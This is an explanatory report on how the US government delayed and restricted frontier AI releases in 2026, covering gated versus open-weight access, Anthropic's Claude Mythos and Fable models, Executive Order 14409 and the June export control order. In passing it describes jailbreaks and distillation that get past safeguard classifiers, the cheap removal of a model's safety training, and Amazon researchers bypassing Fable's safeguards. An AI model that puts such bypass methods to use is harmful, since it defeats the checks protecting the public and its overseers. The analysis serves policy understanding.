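# Government Restriction of Frontier AI Releases, and Gated Access as an Alternative to Open Release

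## What it means to release, gate or withhold a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies train these models, and for years those companies decided largely on their own who could use them. In 2026 the US government began to influence and delay releases, and in one case halted one, mainly because of what the models can do in cyberattacks. The dispute that followed centers on whether withholding a model keeps dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, and how much of the value of a full release a restricted service can provide.

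Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Everyone else has to send requests to a computer that holds the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described AI software as both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the weights.

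### Four ways a model reaches users

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or take back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Its own staff | All use | Everything |
| Service for chosen partners | Approved organisations | Requests and answers | Each partner's access, the safeguards, the model |
| General availability | Any customer | Requests and answers, from many more strangers | Each customer's access, the safeguards, the model |
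| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing, on copies run elsewhere | Nothing, on copies already downloaded |

The company that trains a model uses it first, and may keep using it internally even when the public has no access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Anthropic first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure, according to the model's system card, a document on its tests and risks. Outsiders see little of this stage. Developers increasingly use internal models to automate AI research, with limited external oversight, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, a drug company must file trial protocols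 with its regulator before and during testing, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

When a developer offers a model as a service to chosen partners, the weights stay on computers it controls. The developer can log or cap a partner's requests, or close the account. But it cannot see who is using the account, and Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that approved users can share their passwords or screens.

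General availability means offering the hosted model to any customer. The developer keeps the same controls, but some customers are hostile and there are too many to vet by hand, so much of the screening has to be automatic. A safeguard classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. People who want the blocked answers look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Customers can also copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Closing a customer's account does not retrieve the answers they have already collected. Shevlane proposed query quotas to limit distillation, and Anthropic later built classifiers that look for distillation attempts and pass those requests to a weaker model.

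In an open-weight release, the developer puts the model's weights online for anyone to download. A developer that hosts its model can monitor it for abuse, update its safeguards or retire it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that the developer can do none of these things to a copy someone has downloaded. Whoever has the copy can also retrain it, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

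Even when a model's weights are public, the hardware needed to run it can limit who uses it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision. A student couldn't afford that, but a state or a rich criminal group easily could, and others can rent the chips. Smaller models need less hardware. Small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, run on a personal computer.

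People use "open release" for both a hosted model that anyone may use and a model whose weights anyone may download. Claude Fable 5 was open only in the first sense, because Anthropic put it on general sale in June 2026 but kept the weights private. The company later suspended access to the model and then restored it, which it could not have done with copies of the weights on other people's computers.

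### Where the distinctions come from

The argument about these options goes back to GPT-2, a model that now looks tiny. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published the weights of only the smallest of its four versions. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives the release schedule: 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped there would be time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

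During those nine months, four outside research groups studied the model under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. OpenAI also monitored forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no sign of anyone carrying them out. It admitted that it could not observe states or sophisticated criminals. Meanwhile, students rebuilt the model. One at the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. By November, OpenAI conceded in a report that motivated actors could replicate the results whatever it withheld.

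It is hard to say whether the delay worked, because the absence of visible misuse is equally consistent with a successful precaution and with a model too weak to be worth misusing. The report lends some support to the second explanation, since it found that it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages consistently without much human oversight. The replication is firmer evidence that the delay gave only a short lead, since students were able to close it within nine months.

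Beyond its timing, Shevlane objected to the GPT-2 approach because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and nothing stopped users from modifying the versions they had. Shevlane called this approach selective disclosure and argued that it suits facts better than technology. There is no amount of how-to knowledge that people can use only for good. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that makes it produce text, because its output was often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Recipients can also pass a file on, and whoever released it cannot take it back.

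Shevlane called the alternative to open release "structured access", in which users interact with the model in a controlled way but never receive the model itself. It requires use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the limits or building a copy without them. GPT-3 was an early example. OpenAI gave approved customers access over the internet, allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

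One worry is that gating a model hands power to its developer. Shevlane replied that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Giving people that say would require governments or independent bodies to set rules for access. This reply is good where such rules exist, but without them the developer decides how others use the model.

Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 report at OpenAI before moving to the model-hosting company Hugging Face, then arranged the options on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open, with training data and code included. More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but give the developer less control over the risks. Gating is a separate choice, because a developer can restrict either a hosted model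 or a download to selected people. Restricting downloads works badly. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

### Why cyber capability made the question urgent

Nobody had yet seen the harms that people feared from GPT-2, but by 2026 developers could measure the danger directly. Software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider crash a program or take it over. An exploit is a working method of using one. A defender looks for a vulnerability, may write an exploit to prove that it is serious, and then writes a patch to fix it. An attacker also looks for vulnerabilities and writes exploits, but doesn't write the patch. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits is therefore useful to both, and both may send it the same request,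 such as "find a vulnerability in this program".

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching flaws. Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack. The company tested it on flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview turned them into working exploits 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for Opus 4.6. Anthropic engineers with no security training left it overnight to find a way to take over a remote machine and had a complete exploit in the morning. These are the developer's own tests, but the British government's AI Security Institute also found "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s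 cyber capabilities*.

Maintainers could not patch vulnerabilities as fast as the model found them. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Even a patch can help attackers. It shows them where the flaw was, and *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a roadmap to the bug". Attackers can then exploit the flaw on the many machines that are updated late.

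Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually. This prediction rests mostly on an analogy with fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until something breaks. People once feared fuzzers would help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues also write that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly, a concern supported by the Firefox numbers and the backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities. If both predictions are right, it matters a great deal who gets the model first.

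### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It offered members of a programme called Project Glasswing a hosted version for defensive security work only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised them up to $100 million in free usage.

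Anthropic's first reason for limiting access was the model's ability to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to combine separate flaws into a complete chain of attack. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model. Finally, it wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Until then, only the developer, the government and chosen partners would have the capability. The estimate was in line with the International AI Safety Report (2025), which put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Like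 OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic limited access to gain time, but in this case there were thousands of specific flaws to repair.

Anthropic chose to withhold the model, and none of its own rules required it to. The system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Some critics accused the company of overhyping its product. The British results are evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the capability for publicity, but they do not show whether withholding the model was the right response.

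A case of withholding under pressure soon followed. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic proposed to give Mythos access to about 70 more organisations, for a total of around 120, and that the White House objected on security grounds. Officials also reportedly feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve them without hindering the government's own use. The same week, Anthropic was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had accessed Mythos without permission.

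Withholding a model by choice and withholding it under government pressure look the same to an organisation without access. But a developer that withholds by choice can end the restriction when it likes, while one under pressure needs someone else's consent. Anthropic published its reasons for restricting access, whereas the public learned of the White House's reasons for objecting to wider access from unnamed sources. On June 2, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, so the White House's objection had at most delayed the expansion.

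A week later Anthropic launched the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to every customer, with classifiers that redirect most risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing partners. Nine weeks earlier, the company had judged a model of this class too dangerous to sell. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, had just suggested that AI supply might split into a public tier and a restricted one, and Anthropic used one set of weights for both. The term "gated service" covers both versions, because access to Mythos 5 depends on who the user is and Fable 5 blocks certain abilities for everyone. Lawfare reports that OpenAI had already taken a broader approach, giving qualified defenders graduated access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model.

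The main dates of 2026:

- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing partners.
- **June 2:** Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.
- **June 2:** A US executive order creates the category of "covered frontier model", for models with advanced cyber capabilities.
- **June 9:** Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for all customers and Claude Mythos 5 for partners.
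- **June 12:** A US export control order leads Anthropic to suspend both models, which it later restores.
- **October 6:** Anthropic opens a three-tier access programme for security professionals.

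## How the US government restricts releases without a ban

Congress has not given any federal agency the power to approve AI models before release. In 2026 the Trump administration still influenced who could use the most capable ones, mostly without issuing legal orders to developers. In every case below, the developer kept the weights, so officials were influencing the public's or partners' access to a hosted service.

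| Means | Who acted | Legal force | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement, from February | The Pentagon, against Anthropic | Binding on the Pentagon and on contractors' work for it | Kept its terms and sued |
| Objection, in April | The White House, to Anthropic | No known legal order | Held talks, then widened access in June |
| Review, from June 2 | The president, by executive order | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | Each developer decides whether to take part |
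| Request, in June | The administration, to OpenAI | No permission needed, according to the White House | Objected, limited access for 13 days, then released |
| Accord, on September 29 | The White House, with six companies | Voluntary | Signed, and accepted deadlines in December |

### The "supply chain risk" label

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over military use of Claude, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept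 such a term by February 27. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

In a social media post on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. The label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Hegseth also wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Read literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from any cloud company that also sells to the Pentagon. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) points out that neither post cited any legal authority.

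The formal orders were narrower. On March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The reasons came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

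The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and struck them down on August 27, finding that they violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and federal law, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). Lin wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

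Anthropic has so far lost in Washington. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, declined to pause the other designation but promised to move quickly because the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On September 25, the court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon, which can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

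The two courts applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. They also disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Under the 2018 procurement law that the majority applied, a risk exists if someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch, but the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department would need new versions.

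This reasoning could apply to other developers, since every developer of a hosted model decides how the next version behaves. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" more narrowly, as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the panel's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The label remains in force for now. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree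 to rehear the case. Morse bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

The label never stopped Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. It matters for releases because it showed what could happen to a developer that refused the government, and how far one department's contract terms could reach. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told Axios that regulating by contract gives great power to the agency that negotiates the contract, because its terms become the administration's de facto policy. Other agencies then look for exceptions, as they did here. Several were soon testing Mythos Preview while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court.

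### The objection to wider Mythos access

By late April the White House was trying both to bring Anthropic back into government use and to limit who else could use its best model, Mythos. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House objected to extending Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120 in the same week that officials were working on an executive action to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use Anthropic's models, including Mythos.

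The two reported reasons were security and a shortage of computing power. The forum leak, which happened on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, had made the security worry concrete. The worry about computing power concerned the government's own work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, was already using the model.

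An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organisations. The Next Web reports that Anthropic was considering a very large fundraising round, partly to secure enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale, which suggests that its capacity was limited. The two reports don't contradict each other, because Anthropic could need more capacity for future growth and still have enough for 70 extra customers.

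If the White House objected because of computing power, it was acting as a large customer that wanted priority over other customers, some of which maintained software that needed patching. That would have had little to do with keeping a dangerous tool from attackers. A security objection should have applied to later expansions too, yet the expansion of June 2 added twice as many partners as the White House had opposed about five weeks earlier. The talks may have produced better vetting or more capacity, but neither side has explained what changed.

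Neither news account mentions a legal order behind the objection, so Anthropic could presumably have gone ahead in April. It chose to talk with the government instead, while suing one part of it and trying to sell to the rest.

### Executive Order 14409

On the day Anthropic announced the new partners, Trump signed an executive order that turned this sort of consultation into a procedure. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set it up. For a developer that takes part, the procedure works like this:

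1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
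4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. They use the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run until the release to partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft, whose signing Trump postponed in May, called for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Politico. The final order cut the government's period by two thirds, but if the draft's 90 days ran until general availability, the total delay under the two versions could be similar.

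Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the officials decide what is appropriate. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a developer that knew the test could train its model to score below the threshold. But a developer planning a launch must either guess or ask whether its model will qualify.

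#### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protection is narrow because it only limits what officials can read into that one section. Section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. It also says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue the government for breaking the clause. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used one of those existing powers, export control, against Anthropic's newest models.

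The order also contains no penalty for staying out. In the law firm briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues nevertheless expect that companies outside the framework could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or being chosen as trusted partners. TechTarget doubts that the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies. The law firm Ropes & Gray expresses the same doubt in the title of its briefing, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order: A Voluntary Framework with Mandatory Implications* (2026). Lawyers and trade journalists made these predictions before the framework existed, and law firms have an interest in telling clients to prepare. The predictions are still plausible because nearly every frontier developer wants government business.

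Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order added a designation by an intelligence agency and gave the government a role in choosing the first customers. The report says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

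#### The unpublished framework and open-weight models

The government has not published the framework that resulted in August. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm whether it leaves out open-weight models.

The order does not exclude open-weight models. It refers to "AI models" in general, and its clause against licensing mentions "publication" and "distribution" as well as release. But the procedure suits hosted models much better. If something goes wrong, the developer of a hosted model can stop at any stage, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop the release after publishing the weights. The government's tests would matter more before an open-weight release, because they would be the last chance to act on a bad result. Since the framework is voluntary, a foreign developer of open-weight models can also ignore it.

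#### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2 to deal with the flaws that these models find. The Treasury was to work with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which patches should come first, and coordinate scanning so that organisations don't search the same software separately.

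This addresses the main weakness in the case for a head start, which is that a few weeks of early access help little if the backlog of unpatched flaws takes months to fix. The order also told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Those organisations have small security teams, and developers are unlikely to choose them as launch partners.

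Funding is one problem for the clearinghouse, since the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency's report also warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Without a shared list, though, separate teams can waste time on the same bugs, so the clearinghouse has to be quick and very well protected to be worth the risk.

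### The GPT-5.6 preview

The administration began using this approach before the framework was ready. On June 26, five weeks before the deadline for the classified benchmark, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request. OpenAI made the model generally available as a hosted service on July 9.

OpenAI complied with the request but objected to the arrangement. The White House said that companies do not need its permission to release a model. Both positions can be sincere. No rule required OpenAI to wait, and the executive order expressly avoided creating one. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export control order had led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models. OpenAI also had a deal with the Pentagon, made within hours of the action against Anthropic in February. A company in that position could worry about the consequences of refusing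 even if nobody threatened it.

CNBC reported in July that officials were choosing who got access. That goes further than the executive order, which describes a joint choice by the developer and the government. Who chooses matters even for a period as short as 13 days, because a developer choosing alone may favour its best customers, while officials may favour companies with political connections. Either could leave out a small organisation that maintains important software. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot judge how well the administration chose.

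OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for only thirteen days. Anthropic had voluntarily kept Mythos-class models from the general public for nine weeks, almost five times as long. The benefit to defenders was probably small. In thirteen days, a well-staffed company can scan some of its own code and fix the worst flaws, but many organisations need much longer to install patches. The government did get time to examine GPT-5.6, which may have been the main purpose for officials who had no benchmark yet.

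### The September accord and the December deadlines

By autumn the administration was asking companies for promises about how they manage their models. On September 29 Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord on what the government calls "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories described the accord as "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

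The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Some of the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

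None of these commitments delays a release or gives the government early access. Unlike the June order, however, they could cover how a company uses a model internally before anyone outside has it. How much they achieve will depend on the auditors, and the terms for the audits are weak. Each company hires its own auditors, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on December 31 could report after several more models have come out.

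Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. The companies were therefore negotiating a voluntary agreement with an official who had already helped to exclude one of them from defence work, although that does not make the accord coercive.

### Whether "voluntary" still means voluntary

Critics of these arrangements argue that a voluntary process becomes compulsory, even without an explicit threat, once the government has shown that it can impose a ban. Suppose complying with a request costs a company *D* in delayed sales, a forced halt would cost it *L*, and refusing brings a halt with probability *p*. Complying is cheaper whenever *D* is less than *p* × *L*. If a halt would cost ten times as much as the delay, a company that cares only about money should comply if it thinks the probability is above 10%. A developer might have put that probability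 near zero before June 2026, but it could no longer do so after the export control order.

GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI objected but complied anyway, which suggests it was under pressure. The Congressional Research Service also saw a possible connection between the forced suspension of Anthropic's models and industry compliance with the voluntary process, and suggested that Congress consider it.

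But companies had cooperated before the government had imposed any ban. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to early government testing, and leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. In April Anthropic was already discussing its list of partners with the government. OpenAI may also have had reasons to comply in June that were unrelated to a ban, such as its government contracts or its own concern about cyberattacks. A clear test would need a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway, and none of these cases includes one.

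Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon comes closest, and it counts against the strong form of the claim. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand despite an explicit deadline and a serious threat. It suffered consequences, but it kept its terms and won one of its two cases. The calculation above can explain this, because *D* was much larger. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permanently give up two limits it considered essential, while OpenAI had to wait 13 days. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that developers with a lot to lose will probably accept short delays they dislike, and may well refuse demands that would hurt them more.

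Even a short delay made at the government's request is harder to challenge than a formal order. A company can grant a request without announcing it, and the public learned of the April objection only from unnamed officials, so few reported delays would be weak evidence that officials had stopped asking. A company that wanted to sue would have no order to contest and very little time. The D.C. Circuit promised on April 8 to handle Anthropic's case quickly but ruled more than five months later. OpenAI's 13-day delay would have ended long before a judge could rule, which is one argument for writing the process into law.

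## The export control order of June 2026

Until June 12, 2026, officials had influenced who could use frontier models through contracts, objections and a voluntary review. That day the Commerce Department issued an order, enforceable by criminal penalties, that barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had shut off both models for every customer. Anthropic could do this because both were hosted services and it had kept the weights.

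### Eighteen days

Before the launch on June 9, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had also approved the launch, according to a person close to the company cited by Reuters in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

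Then researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and provides it with computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government, and Politico described 24 hours of tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials. Bracy summarises both reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

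The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

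Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and many foreign employees may use an American company's account. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone and left its older models running.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met officials almost every day. The first result came on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, including many from the Fortune 500, according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*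 (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

Mythos came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. Commerce could review a list of 100 known organisations that would use it, whereas Fable was open to the general public. The Amazon finding also concerned Fable's safeguards, some of which Mythos partners had permission to work without.

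On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic had made some concessions by then. It had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and Lutnick's June 26 letter mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without details. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power for government tests. It described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much of this was offered in exchange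 for getting the models back.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export of commodities, software and technology. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. The controls also apply to "reexports" from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a foreign country.

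BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items with technical specifications, so exporters can check whether they need a licence. No entry on the list covered Fable or Mythos. The Biden administration had created an entry for the weights of certain closed models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule containing that entry.

BIS can also bypass the list by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*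 calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world instead of a few suspect buyers.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with a "military-intelligence end user" or in a "military-intelligence end use". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the section deals with users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order also covered Canadians and Japanese. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

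The government could reply that a worldwide rule is needed because a Chinese intelligence officer can sign up through a Canadian company. This is a reasonable argument, since the section does cover diversion. But a rule based on nationality is poorly suited to addressing false identities, because the officer could also sign up through an American company, and the order did not restrict Americans' access.

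The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The same statute sets out a process for interagency consultation and public notice. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether the department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

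Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. This may be right for ordinary is-informed letters, but it doesn't obviously resolve the question about § 4817, which has its own process.

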